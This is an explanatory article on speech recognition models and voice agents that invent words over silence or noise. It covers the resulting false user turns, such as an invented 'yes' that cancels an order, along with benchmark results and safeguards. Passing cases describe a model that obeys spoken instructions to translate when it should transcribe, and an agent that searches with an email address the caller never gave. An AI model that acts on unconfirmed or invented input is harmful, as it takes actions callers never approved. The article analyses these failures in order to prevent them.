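*HalluAudio* (2026) is a benchmark for hallucination in audio language models, a name for speech language models that answer questions about sounds of all kinds. When given audio without intelligible speech, many of the models invented transcripts, ranging from everyday remarks to long statements on unrelated topics. Some abstained or acknowledged uncertainty. *HalluAudio* attributes the inventions partly to a lack of training examples in which the correct answer is that nothing is there.

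Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MECAT*, give the answers of individual models for two silent clips. The models had to describe the speech in each clip, not transcribe it:

| Model | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no speech | no speech |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no speech | no speech |
| Gemini 3 Flash | a man speaking continuously | a man counting "uno, dos, tres" before a guitar plays |
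| Gemini 3 Pro | no speech | an urgent, hushed monologue |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201 | no speech | no speech |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | "I'm gonna be a daddy" | "you" |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | "Thank you" | "Thank you" |

Of the 15 audio language models tested, 11 described speech in at least one of the two clips, and 6 did so in both. The instruction probably contributed, because it asked the models to describe "the speech content in this audio", which implies that there is some. A transcriber trained almost entirely on clips with speech has a similar problem.

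The two Gemini 3 models scored higher than the Gemini 2.5 models at describing real speech but did worse on the two silent clips. Two clips are far too few to show that Gemini has become worse at recognising silence, but they do show that a model can score better on speech and still make new errors on silence. The benchmark's speech score leaves out the silent clips, so an invented monologue over silence doesn't lower it.

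Models unrelated to Whisper also produce "Thank you" in their answers. They may have learned it from the same kinds of video, or from transcripts written by older transcribers. Niu and colleagues used automatic transcription to build their benchmark and added a step to remove hallucinated phrases. Developers who train models on machine transcripts without such a step could pass the phrases on to the next model.

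### Translating speech or obeying it

A large language model can follow instructions, which is useful in an assistant but a risk in a transcriber. If a user says "please translate this into Chinese", the correct transcript consists of those words. A speech language model may output a translation instead. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, studied this failure in four models, including Qwen3-ASR and Kimi-Audio. They also found three others:

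- The model translates part of a sentence that mixes Chinese and English, although the speaker didn't ask for a translation.
- It repeats a phrase that the speaker said only once.
- It leaves out most of what the speaker said.

They call all four hallucinations, but not all of them fit the narrower definition, text that corresponds to nothing said. A translation keeps the speaker's meaning but is in the wrong language. An almost empty transcript is closer to a false silence, so speech language models can invent text for one clip and lose real speech in another.

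The study doesn't show how common these failures are. For each model and type of failure, the researchers searched for recordings that caused it and kept 400 for testing. All the recordings contain speech.

Their remedy makes the decoder rely more on the audio. At each step, it keeps the most probable token and any others that are nearly as probable:

$$\log P(y)\ge \log P(y_{\text{top}})-\delta$$

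Here *y* is a candidate token, *y*<sub>top</sub> is the most probable one, and δ sets how far behind a candidate may be. With δ at 0.60, a candidate needs at least 55 percent of the top token's probability. The method then picks the remaining candidate that best fits the audio. If a speaker uses the English word "meeting" in a Chinese sentence, and the model assigns 0.40 to the Chinese translation and 0.30 to "meeting", the cut-off is 0.22. Both stay in, and the sound should favour "meeting".

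The repair removed 39 to 57 percent of the failures, according to an automatic detector, and hardly changed the WER on ordinary speech. But when Kuang and colleagues compared the repaired transcripts with the correct text, only 29 percent were faithful. Another 52 percent contained ordinary recognition errors, and most of the rest still had a failure of the same or another type.

The method probably wouldn't help much with silence. When Whisper invents text, the end token is on average much less probable than the best word, so it would fall far below the cut-off. The gap may be smaller in speech language models, but the study doesn't measure it. Removing the cut-off and choosing by sound alone isn't a solution either, because it raised Qwen3-ASR's WER by more than 600 percentage points.

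Some transcribers also accept a written prompt from the developer, for instance with the names of a company's products, and that text can end up in the transcript. A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported in November 2025 that gpt-4o-transcribe returned parts of its prompt for short or silent audio, and by February 2026 another user had reported that gpt-4o-mini-transcribe leaked its prompt. These individual reports don't show how often this happens. The cause may be similar to what makes Whisper repeat earlier text during long pauses. A list of known phrases like "Thanks for watching" wouldn't catch this text, but the developer can check whether a transcript repeats the prompt.

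## How words nobody said become a turn in a conversation

In a chained voice agent, a single noise can produce a false user turn. Suppose a customer phones an online shop, and the agent asks, "I can cancel the order and refund your card. Shall I go ahead?" The customer wants to ask her husband first, so she says nothing. Then a door slams, the speech-to-text model transcribes the noise as agreement, and the agent tells her it has cancelled the order.

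### From a slammed door to a user message

The slam lasts a tenth of a second, and the VAD wrongly classifies it as speech. The sample settings in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) keep the 300 milliseconds before any detected speech and end the turn after 800 milliseconds of silence. With those settings, the slam becomes a clip of up to 1.2 seconds that is mostly silence. The transcriber outputs "Okay." for this clip. Because the language model's last message was a question, it treats "Okay." as the answer, calls the tool that cancels orders, and writes the confirmation that the speech synthesiser reads aloud.

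The language model receives no indication that the word was doubtful. In Cloudflare's *Voice*, a toolkit for building voice agents, the developer's code receives the transcript as a plain string and passes it on as a message with the role "user". The string doesn't include a no-speech probability or the probability of each word, even if the transcriber computed them. Developers can add a check that drops a transcript before the language model runs, but the check also receives only the text. Cloudflare's sample check drops anything shorter than three characters, so it would delete a spoken "no" written without a full stop and keep an invented "Okay."

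*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, accounts for this when a language model grades a conversation. According to its grading instructions, the language model in a chained agent "had no way to know what the user actually said or heard" beyond the transcript, so the grader shouldn't mark the agent's question as confusing just because the user's answer doesn't fit. But the grader should mark down a speech-to-speech agent that mishears the user and acts on the mistake.

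### Why live calls are difficult

Salama lists silence among the edge cases where voice applications tend to fail. One reason is that a live agent cuts the audio into turns, so a noise often reaches the transcriber as a separate clip about a second long. Whisper often invents text for clips that short.

Callers are also silent for much of a call, while they listen to the agent or look for an order number. In *The Voice on the Line*, Zolkepli (2026) examined one side of recorded call-centre calls and found that 51 percent of the audio was digital silence, because the line carried nothing between the speaker's turns. The share may differ on calls to voice agents, but it gives an idea of how much empty audio a transcriber could receive.

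A VAD in front of the transcriber would remove most of that silence, but some designs send it anyway. Cloudflare's toolkit streams the user's audio to the transcriber for the whole call and relies on the transcriber to detect when an utterance has ended. In *Hallucination on audio with no speech*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes sending microphone audio to the Whisper service five seconds at a time. When the user was silent, the service returned random text. The sample transcript includes the address of a US government website and a request to "leave a like and subscribe". The developer had added a prompt telling the model not to make up words, and the model repeated that prompt several times in the transcript.

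Phone calls add noise and remove detail from the sound. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) imitates them by compressing a simulated caller's voice to phone quality, dropping short pieces of audio, muffling some sentences, and mixing in traffic, ringing phones and barking dogs. The lost detail makes it harder for a transcriber to tell a cough from a short word.

On a speakerphone, the agent's own voice can also return through the microphone. Echo cancellation software subtracts this sound, but some of it can remain. The transcriber may then write down the agent's words correctly, and the language model receives them as the user's, which creates a false user turn without a hallucination. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, lists insufficient noise suppression or echo cancellation among the technical causes of the behaviour its participants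 had to manage, along with VAD errors and overly sensitive speech recognition.

### What a false user turn does to the conversation

Someone reading a meeting transcript can notice "Thanks for watching" at the end, check the recording and delete the line. In a live call, nobody reads the transcript before the agent acts on it. The speech-to-speech agents that Ray and colleagues tested began to reply an average of 1.15 to 1.43 seconds after the user stopped speaking. Chained agents also have to answer quickly to keep a conversation going.

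In the mildest case, the agent replies when nobody has spoken, saying "You're welcome" to an invented "Thank you", as the agent in the Vapi thread may have done. But if the agent is following a script, an invented "okay" can move it on to the next question before the user has answered the current one.

Noise can also make an agent stop speaking, even when the transcriber writes nothing. According to Zolkepli, LiveKit's software pauses the agent once the VAD has registered half a second of speech. That half second includes the time the VAD waits before marking the speech as over, so about a tenth of a second of actual noise is enough. In Zolkepli's live tests, late transcripts caused more pauses than noise did. The transcriber sometimes returned the caller's last words after the turn had ended, when the agent was already replying, and the agent then paused. Text invented for the end of a turn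 could probably interrupt a reply in the same way.

Noise could also change the language of a conversation if the developer hasn't set the language in advance. Whisper then picks a language from the audio, and noise provides little evidence for any language. If it writes "Vielen Dank" during an English call, the language model may reply in German. The available reports of wrong-language transcripts concern real speech. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer found that Chinese speech could appear in the transcript as Japanese or Korean. In *Transcription errors in realtime API*, a user of OpenAI's service asked for a way to force English transcripts. Noise plausibly causes such switches too, but these reports don't establish it.

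Invented words are more serious when the agent takes them as consent. The rules that Ray and colleagues gave their retail agent require it to list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This protects the customer if the agent has misunderstood the request, but an invented "yes" also satisfies the rule. The risk is greatest just after the question, when the agent has stopped talking and is waiting for a short answer, because "yes", "yeah" and "okay" are among the words that many transcribers invent.

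An agent with tools can act on an invented word. The agent in the LiveKit thread, for example, could end a call after someone coughed, and hanging up is hard to undo. OpenAI warns that when transcripts trigger tool calls, transcription errors propagate through the system. Nobody seems to have published a confirmed case in which an invented "yes" led to a purchase or a cancelled order, or a count of how often false user turns trigger tools. The known production cases are developers' forum reports, which show that the problem occurs in real products but not how many calls it affects.

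The false message can also affect the rest of the call. Cloudflare's toolkit stores each conversation in a database that survives restarts and sends the earlier messages to the language model at every turn. Suppose the shop's customer says a minute later, "I'm still not sure about that order." The history contains the "Okay" she never said, so the model may respond as if she has changed her mind and offer to place the order again. If the system summarises the call for a human colleague, it may write that she agreed to the cancellation.

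### When the reply doesn't depend on the transcript

A speech-to-speech model answers the audio directly, so the transcript may not have influenced the reply. According to OpenAI's current reference for Realtime, its live voice service, a separate transcriber runs alongside the model that replies, and the user's transcript can arrive before or after the reply. OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript as "a rough guide" because it may differ from how the model interpreted the audio.

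In an example from OpenAI, the transcript reads "I had otoo accident", but the model correctly replies that the user had an auto accident. A developer using Google's Gemini Live reported in a thread that they said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript showed "My wife isn't well", yet the model responded about the wifi. Others in the thread reported similar mismatches, including with later versions. In *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, a developer asked how to record the transcript that the model uses. The reply was that no such transcript exists, because the model doesn't convert the audio to text first.

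These examples involve misheard speech, but the same arrangement can also log words that nobody said and that the model never acted on. In *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, a developer reports transcripts that lacked phrases that were in the audio, "and the other way around too". A "yes" in such a log is therefore weak evidence that the user said it or that the model acted on it, and an empty transcript doesn't prove that the model ignored a noise.

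When OpenAI's voice activity detection (VAD) detects the end of speech, the service adds the recorded audio to the conversation as a user message. With the sample settings, it also generates a reply automatically. If the VAD mistakes a door slam for speech, the slam still becomes a user message, stored as audio rather than as an invented "Okay." The model may recognise the sound as noise, but it has to do so each time.

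OpenAI's service can add silence to a conversation on purpose. If the developer sets an idle timeout and the VAD finds no speech for that long after the agent's last reply, the service adds the audio from that period and generates a reply, so the agent can ask whether the user is still there. If transcription is switched on, the separate transcriber also receives that audio. Any words it logs could be invented, although OpenAI notes that the clip may contain speech the VAD missed.

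A developer can get a transcript closer to the model's interpretation by sending a second request that asks the same model to write down what the user said. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to return nothing if the turn contains only silence or noise. In OpenAI's examples, this second request costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate transcriber if it includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it includes the whole conversation. Because the model processes the audio again, it could still interpret an unclear sound differently than it did for the reply.

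Developers who use the displayed transcript to trigger actions face the same problem as those who build a chained agent. Even without a transcript, a model can act on something the user never said. In one of the conversations that Ray and colleagues analysed, a customer was explaining that a jigsaw puzzle was too difficult for her child when the agent, which ran on Gemini Live, searched for her account by giving its search tool an email address she had never provided. This differs from inventing text over noise, because she was speaking at the time.

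### How often noise interrupts an agent

The available benchmarks measure interruptions, reactions to noise and completed tasks, but nobody seems to have published the number of false user turns per call for a chained agent.

Zolkepli's tests measure interruptions in the most detail. LiveKit agents held whole conversations with simulated callers, either on a clean line or with babble, street sounds, household sounds, music or another person's voice in the background, each noise at three levels. Zolkepli counted a pause by the agent as false if the caller hadn't spoken in the two seconds before it. Across all the calls, most of them noisy, agents without a filter paused falsely 2.77 times per minute of agent speech, or about once every 22 seconds. During the greeting, the rate was 5.52 per minute. On a clean line, the agent never paused falsely after the caller's first word.

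Real speech in the background caused many of the false pauses. Another person's voice was on the line in 3 of the 16 test conditions, and in those the rate after the caller's first word was 9.35 false pauses a minute. If the agent spoke for about the same time in each condition, that voice caused roughly 70 percent of the false pauses after the greeting, and the other kinds of background averaged about 0.9 a minute.

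Another of Zolkepli's results allows a rough estimate of false user turns. While the caller was silent, the VAD reported the start of speech 3.04 times a minute, or about six times in a call with two minutes of silence. If each of these produced a separate clip and the transcriber wrote words for half of the clips, the agent would receive about three false user turns. If it wrote words for 5 percent of them, the agent would receive one false turn in about every three such calls. The half and the 5 percent are assumptions, and some of the clips would contain real words from the other voice.

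A standard noise suppressor raised the rate of false pauses from 2.77 to 5.33 a minute, because the VAD is more likely to classify a background voice as speech once the noise around it is removed. Zolkepli also trained a model to pass on only the caller's voice, which lowered the rate to 0.54. But the VAD then missed 2.7 percent of the caller's turns, up from 0.4 percent, and the WER of Whisper large-v3 on the caller's turns rose from 7.4 to 15.6 percent.

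### How speech-to-speech agents react to coughs and bystanders

Ray and colleagues gave three speech-to-speech agents customer-service tasks with simulated callers, who sometimes coughed, sneezed, sniffled or spoke to someone else. They counted it as an error if the agent stopped talking within one second of such a sound or started talking within two seconds.

| Agent | Coughs, sneezes and sniffles ignored | Remarks to others ignored | User turns answered |
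|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 34% | 45% | 81% |
| xAI, Grok Voice Agent | 58% | 21% | 91% |

OpenAI's agent answered every user turn but reacted to almost every cough. Google's agent ignored more of the sounds but left about a fifth of the user's turns unanswered. xAI's agent ignored more coughs than Google's and answered more turns, so an agent can ignore more noise without missing more real speech. The percentages don't distinguish a short pause from a full reply. They describe models released between December 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

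In one example of an error, the agent was asking a customer to confirm an exchange when the customer told someone else, "Give me a moment." The agent stopped and replied, "Sure, take your time." The customer was just starting to answer the question, and the reply made her break off mid-sentence.

Noise had a smaller effect on whether the agents finished their tasks. The average share of completed retail tasks fell from 55 to 51 percent with background noise, sudden sounds, gaps and muffling, and from 55 to 47 percent with coughs, remarks to others, interruptions and sounds like "mm-hmm" instead. Ray and colleagues say the simulated callers were more patient than real ones, so real callers might give up more often.

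An older benchmark tested reactions to a stranger talking in the distance while the agent was speaking. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, measured how often five systems responded to what the stranger said, and how often they responded when the user really did interrupt:

| System | Responded to background speech | Responded to a real interruption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 93% | 78% |
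| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 70% | 33% |
| Freeze-Omni | 63% | 72% |
| Moshi | 21% | 50% |
| Nova Sonic | 1% | 24% |

Amazon's Nova Sonic almost never answered the stranger, but it also failed to respond to three quarters of the user's interruptions. Moshi's 21 percent overstates how well it did, because in another 71 percent of cases it said something irrelevant or fell silent. The test used no coughs, traffic or other non-speech sounds, so it measures whether a system can tell who is speaking to it. The later versions also focus on other abilities. According to *What Did I Just Say?* (2026), version 2 tests longer conversations and version 3 tests tool use with recordings of hesitant human speech.

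*FD-Bench* (2025), which *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes as unrelated despite the similar name, did add noise. It reports that the systems handled sudden noises fairly well but had more trouble with steady background noise. It also suggests that Moshi may have mistaken some of the noise for user input. This could explain a change in Moshi's scores, but the benchmark doesn't confirm it by checking how Moshi interpreted the noise.

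## How a voice agent should treat a doubtful transcript

A transcript is evidence of what a caller said, but the text alone often can't show whether anyone spoke. The transcript "Yes." looks the same whether the caller agreed or a door slammed. A voice agent therefore has to consider other evidence, such as how often callers answer at that point in the conversation and what the audio was like.

### A "yes" after a long silence

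In a made-up example, an online shop's agent asks callers whether to cancel an order. The transcriber recognises every real "yes", but also writes "yes" for 3 percent of the audio windows that contain noise and no speech.

Most callers answer promptly. In the first few seconds after the question, the transcriber receives 450 real yeses and 100 noise-only windows. It transcribes 3 of the noise-only windows as "yes", so 3 of the 453 transcribed yeses, or 0.7 percent, are false.

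Other callers go quiet, perhaps to ask someone else in the room. During these long silences there are only 45 real yeses but 900 noise-only windows, and the transcriber turns 27 of them into "yes". Now 27 of the 72 recorded yeses are false, or 37.5 percent. In general, with *Y* real yeses, *N* noise-only windows and a false-yes rate of *f*,

$$\text{share of false yeses}=\frac{Nf}{Y+Nf}$$

| When the "yes" arrives | Real yeses | Noise-only windows | False-yes rate | False yeses | Share false |
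|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the question | 450 | 100 | 3% | 3 | 0.7% |
| After a long silence | 45 | 900 | 3% | 27 | 37.5% |
| After a long silence, better transcriber | 45 | 900 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 5.7% |

The last row assumes a transcriber that is ten times better, roughly the improvement over "Whisper v2" that Salama claims for OpenAI's December 2025 model. Even then, one in 18 of the late yeses is false. To bring that share back to 0.7 percent, the transcriber would need to be 90 times better, because there are 90 times as many noise-only windows for each real "yes".

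A false-yes rate of 3 percent is probably an overestimate for some transcribers. In the largest test of Whisper large-v3, the model wrote text for 40.3 percent of non-speech clips, and "okay" made up 0.94 percent of that text, or an "okay" for about 0.4 percent of the clips. At that rate, about 7 percent of the late yeses would be false. The false-yes rate would be higher for an agent that also accepts "yeah" or "sure".

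The agent should trust a "yes" that comes soon after its question more than one that comes later. The developer doesn't need a confidence score for this, since the application already has the time of the question.

### What current services return besides text

Information about the audio can help in the same way as a better transcriber. After a long silence, the odds that a "yes" in the transcript is real are 45 to 27, or about 1.7 to 1. Suppose a VAD is ten times as likely to give a high score to a real "yes" as to noise transcribed as "yes". A high score then raises the odds to about 17 to 1, and the share of false yeses among those with high scores falls to 5.7 percent.

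The real gain may be smaller, because a sound that resembles speech can cause errors in both models. If the agent transcribes only what the VAD marks as speech, every "yes" has already passed that check. The exact score still helps, but less than it would for unfiltered audio.

The length of the detected speech is another clue. Nobody can say "thanks for watching" in a tenth of a second. But duration is less useful for short words. *Flux Word-Level Timestamps*, from the speech recognition company Deepgram, includes sample output in which "Hello" lasts 180 milliseconds and "I" only 60.

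Developers can measure speech probability and duration with their own VAD, but they depend on the transcriber for the probability of each word. OpenAI's newer models provide less of this information than its older ones. OpenAI recommends gpt-live-transcribe for live audio, but that model returns no confidence scores or word timestamps. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide showed how to request log-probabilities from gpt-realtime-whisper and advised developers to check that they were available. In the forum thread *logprobs missing from Realtime Transcription API Responses*, a developer reported that a live service had stopped returning these values.

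For recorded files, OpenAI offers token log-probabilities only with gpt-4o-transcribe, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe and the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. OpenAI plans to shut down the first two on February 26, 2027, and recommends gpt-transcribe instead, which does not offer them for recorded files. A team whose safeguards depend on log-probabilities could lose those safeguards when it changes models.

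Deepgram's Flux returns a confidence value, a start time and an end time for every word. It also returns a score for how likely it is that the turn has ended, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone spoke during the turn. According to Deepgram, another field records whether the model, a command from the application or a timeout ended the turn.

### How far to trust a confidence score

Confidence scores from different companies don't measure the same thing. AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?* says the company derives word scores from the model's probabilities for the words it predicts, then averages them to get the transcript's score. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* warns that the value its model returns for each word "isn't truly a confidence score".

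Stock phrases can get past Whisper's own filter because averaging the word probabilities can hide an improbable first word. A developer with access to the individual probabilities could look at the first word separately. A low probability there is a reason to check whether anyone spoke, but it can also mean that the caller mumbled.

The score for a single-word reply isn't averaged over several words, but it can still mislead. The probability of "yes" measures how likely that word is relative to the model's other possible outputs. If the model rarely assigns much probability to an empty transcript, "yes" can get a high score when the audio is only noise, simply because no other word fits better.

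*Confidence scores in speech recognition*, from the speech company Soniox, advises developers to choose a confidence threshold by testing on their own audio, and warns that a score of 0.9 from one provider can't be compared with a 0.9 from another. These are vendors' descriptions, not independent tests of how well the scores identify invented words.

The application can give these values to the language model along with the text. For example, the message could contain "yes", a speech probability of 0.4, a speech duration of 90 milliseconds, and a note that the agent asked its question 20 seconds ago. This is better than sending "yes" alone, but a language model may not weigh the numbers sensibly. For actions with serious consequences, it is safer for ordinary code to apply a threshold that the team has tested. That code can also handle missing values, for instance by having the agent ask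 again.

### Staying silent and asking again

An agent that has to reply to every message will also reply to noise. OpenAI's guide to gpt-realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model, addresses this by giving the model a tool called `wait_for_user`, whose only effect is to end the turn without a spoken reply. The model should call it for silence, hold music, a television or a conversation with someone else, and should not say "I didn't catch that" afterwards.

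If the caller is clearly addressing the agent but the words are unintelligible, OpenAI recommends that the agent briefly ask the caller to repeat them. The agent doesn't need to ask if the caller was just thinking.

The guide's sample instructions are inconsistent about this distinction. One block tells the model to wait if the audio is silent, while another treats silent audio as unclear and tells the model to ask for clarification. A developer who copied both would give the model conflicting rules, which the guide warns against. In an agent that chains separate models, the language model can't make the distinction from the text, so the application would have to make it from the audio.

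Waiting can also stall the call, because a caller who did speak may be waiting for the agent to reply. An idle timeout can end the wait by making the agent ask whether the caller is still there. The agent should not treat the next "yes" as an answer to its earlier question about the order, because the caller could mean "I'm still here."

A reply that doesn't fit the question is another reason to ask again. If the agent asks for a delivery date and receives "Thanks for watching", it can repeat the question without storing an answer. This works for many stock phrases, but not for an invented "yes" after a yes-or-no question, because that reply fits the question, and an error there could do the most harm.

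### Stronger confirmation for serious actions

OpenAI recommends matching the amount of confirmation to the action. The agent can look up an order's status without asking, but before a cancellation or payment it should confirm the amount, the target and the consequence. For irreversible actions, it should get explicit confirmation and, where appropriate, offer to transfer the caller.

Asking a caller to confirm a "yes" is far more useful after a long silence than after a prompt answer. Suppose the shop's agent does this for every recorded "yes", and noise produces a second false "yes" 3 percent of the time. It asks 453 confirmation questions after prompt answers and prevents about 2.9 wrongful cancellations, or one for every 156 questions. It asks only 72 after late answers and prevents about 26, or more than one for every three questions.

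If a wrongful cancellation is 50 times as bad as an extra question, the agent should therefore confirm the late answers and act on the prompt ones. If a wrongful action is 1,000 times as bad, the agent should confirm both kinds of answer. The same comparison of expected harms determines when a transcriber should abstain.

The 3 percent figure for the second question is correct only if the two errors are independent. A steady noise could make the transcriber write "yes" both times, so the second question should ask for a phrase that noise is unlikely to produce, such as "Please say 'cancel my order'." A key press or a button in an app avoids the transcriber, although some callers can't easily use either.

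The developer should be careful about giving the transcriber "cancel my order" as a phrase to expect. The hint is meant to help the transcriber recognise a confirmation, but it could also lead it to transcribe one that nobody spoke. OpenAI lets developers supply such keywords but advises them to check that the keywords don't add unspoken terms to the transcript.

The application should make the final check, rather than leaving it to the model's instructions. OpenAI's guide *Prompting GPT-Live* says the application should check permissions and required confirmations before it acts. It also warns that backend work continues when the model stops speaking. If a caller hears about the cancellation and shouts "stop", the agent may go silent while the cancellation still goes through.

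How sure an agent must be of a transcript should depend on the reply as well as the action. An agent can require a clear "yes" before it cancels an order but accept a doubtful "no", "wait" or "stop", because stopping for noise only loses the caller a few seconds, while ignoring a real "stop" may lead the agent to do something the caller can't reverse. A short delay before the cancellation takes effect, with a message that explains how to undo it, would also let the caller correct some errors that pass every earlier check.

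### Keeping doubtful turns out of the history

A doubtful "yes" left in the conversation history can influence later replies even if the agent doesn't act on it. In a chained agent, the application usually assembles that history, so it can leave out the "yes" until the caller confirms it.

A speech-to-speech service such as OpenAI's Realtime automatically adds the caller's turn to the conversation history. The developer can delete it, but should do so before the model replies. A participant in the forum thread *Realtime API*, about poor phone calls in Portuguese, suggests switching off automatic replies and requesting one only when the application detects with confidence that the caller has finished. This leaves time to check the turn, but makes every reply depend on the developer's code.

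The application could also check the turn with a second transcription request, which in OpenAI's service leaves the conversation unchanged. If the second transcript is empty, the agent can ask again. If it also contains "yes", that is only moderate evidence that the user said it, because the same sound could cause the same error in both models.

Leaving out a real turn also causes problems, because a caller who has already given an address will be annoyed if the agent asks for it as if for the first time. The application can keep the doubtful text separately and ask "Did you say Park Street?" instead of starting over. It should also keep a record for later review, marked as unconfirmed so that the text doesn't appear in a summary as something the caller said.

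### Permission to say "I don't know"

A simpler approach would be to tell the language model to say when it lacks enough information. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about recorded passages. The correct response was to decline when the recording didn't contain the answer.

Researchers compared the speech language model Qwen2-Audio with a two-step system in which Whisper medium transcribed the recording and the language model Qwen2.5 answered from the transcript. They used two prompts, one that only asked for an answer and one that told the model to use only information from the audio and to return a fixed sentence if the answer wasn't there.

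On 100 questions about synthetic speech, allowing the models to abstain seemed to help. Qwen2-Audio went from answering 92.5 percent of the unanswerable questions to answering 17.5 percent, but it also refused 61.7 percent of the answerable ones. The chain went from answering 62.5 percent of the unanswerable questions to answering 2.5 percent, and it refused only 6.7 percent of the answerable ones. From these results, a developer could have concluded that a chain with a careful prompt had nearly solved the problem.

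The researchers then used 376 questions about passages read by 40 people. Crowdworkers had written the 235 unanswerable questions to look as if the passage answered them.

| System | Permission to abstain | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | no | 94.0% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | yes | 69.8% | 79.4% | 0.7% |
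| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | no | 87.2% | 72.3% | 0.7% |
| Whisper and Qwen2.5 | yes | 67.7% | 68.8% | 11.3% |

Even when they were allowed to abstain, both systems made up answers to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions, and the chain's apparent advantage disappeared.

To find out why, Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages. When allowed to abstain, the chain answered 11.1 percent of the unanswerable questions about synthetic speech and 65.9 percent of those about human speech, where Whisper made errors such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". Qwen2-Audio answered 78.6 percent for synthetic speech and 72.2 percent for human speech, a difference that could be due to chance. The chain's earlier rate of 2.5 percent was therefore mainly due to speech that was easier to transcribe, and Qwen2-Audio's earlier 17.5 percent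 was mainly due to easier questions.

All these recordings contain speech, so the experiment doesn't show how often either system would answer a silent caller. It tests whether a model can detect that an answer is missing, which is a different task from detecting that nobody is speaking. Both systems also use fairly small, older models, and the researchers tried only two prompts. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test an instruction like "ignore messages that may be noise" before relying on it.

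### Checking before the model answers

Nesterenko and colleagues also tried to predict when Qwen2-Audio would make up an answer. They trained a simple probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the audio and the question but before it began to answer. To label the training data, they had the model answer each question ten times and counted how often it was wrong.

On the unanswerable questions, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.773, with a 95 percent interval from 0.671 to 0.863. Comparing the meanings of the model's ten answers to each question, a common way to estimate uncertainty, gave 0.506, no better than chance. For 92 percent of these questions, the model either made up an answer all ten times or declined all ten times. Asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement would therefore miss most made-up answers.

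The probe is promising but not ready to control an agent. The researchers reported the best of 16 versions, and only 25 of the 235 questions were ones the model tended to decline. They also didn't test how many good answers the probe would block at a given threshold. A developer who uses a hosted model usually can't read its hidden states.

Their checks also give more reason to doubt the perfect probe scores for Whisper. When questions about the same passage appeared in both the training and test data, the probe had an AUROC near 1.0 because it could rely on the shared audio.

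### Who pays for the extra caution

Every safeguard that makes an agent doubt its input also affects callers who spoke clearly. If a confirmation takes five seconds, asking all 453 callers with a prompt "yes" takes about 38 minutes of their time and prevents three wrongful cancellations. Confirming the late answers takes six minutes and prevents 26. OpenAI warns that a rule to confirm everything causes needless questions before harmless lookups, and that asking permission for obvious steps can make for a poor experience.

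Callers find a repeated question especially frustrating when they have already answered it. OpenAI's guide tells the model not to use the same clarification twice. After one failed attempt, the agent could ask for a single missing detail, offer the keypad or transfer the call.

Rejecting doubtful transcripts can make some callers repeat themselves more than others. In one test, a version of Whisper small retrained to abstain returned nothing for 8.0 percent of clean speech clips but 38.7 percent of clips with accented speakers. If an agent rejected replies at those rates, and each rejection were independent, 28 percent of callers in the first group would have to repeat something in a call with four replies, compared with 86 percent in the second. A single confidence threshold could have a similar effect if the transcriber gives lower scores to accents it recognises badly.

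This is a serious objection to distrusting every low score, but callers still need protection from actions they never approved. People whose speech a transcriber often gets wrong are also more likely to be harmed by an agent that acts on its first guess. It is fairer to limit extra checks to consequential actions and to offer everyone a way to confirm them without speech recognition.

### What to measure before launch

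A team should first test its agent on speech-free recordings from its own phone line or app, including the long silences after important questions. It should count false user turns per hour and, separately, how many contain a word the agent would accept as consent. It should test the whole system together, because a voice activity detector, a transcriber and a filter can interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

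Measuring rare errors requires a lot of audio. If a team tests *n* independent windows and finds no false "yes", the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.3 percent takes about 1,000 windows without a false "yes", or nearly three hours of audio in ten-second windows. Showing that it is low enough to make late yeses as reliable as prompt ones in the shop example would take about 9,000 such windows, or 25 hours.

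The team should also test the same version of the system with real short replies such as "yes", "no" and "stop", and report how many the agent misses, separately for noisy lines, accents and each supported language. OpenAI recommends tracking empty, cut-off and late transcripts separately from word error rate. Its launch checklist doesn't include text that appears when nobody spoke, so a team that followed only the checklist could miss this error. A cost index like the one Borodin and colleagues use can combine missed speech and invented text, but a wrongful cancellation should count for more than an invented "thank you".

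Human recordings are essential for both tests. OpenAI advises against choosing settings from synthetic audio alone, and the chain's very different results with synthetic and human readers show that such a test can be very misleading. Simulated callers are still useful for repeating the same conversation many times, such as to check that the agent never calls the cancellation tool when the caller has said nothing.

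The team also has to measure how many extra questions its safeguards add per call, how much time they take, and how many callers hang up after one. With the callers' permission, it can listen to a sample of the recordings behind accepted yeses to measure directly what share are false. The sample should include plenty of yeses that came after a long silence, because an average over all calls could hide a high error rate among them. In the shop example, 5.7 percent of all recorded yeses are false (30 of 525), but the rate after a long silence is 37.5 percent.
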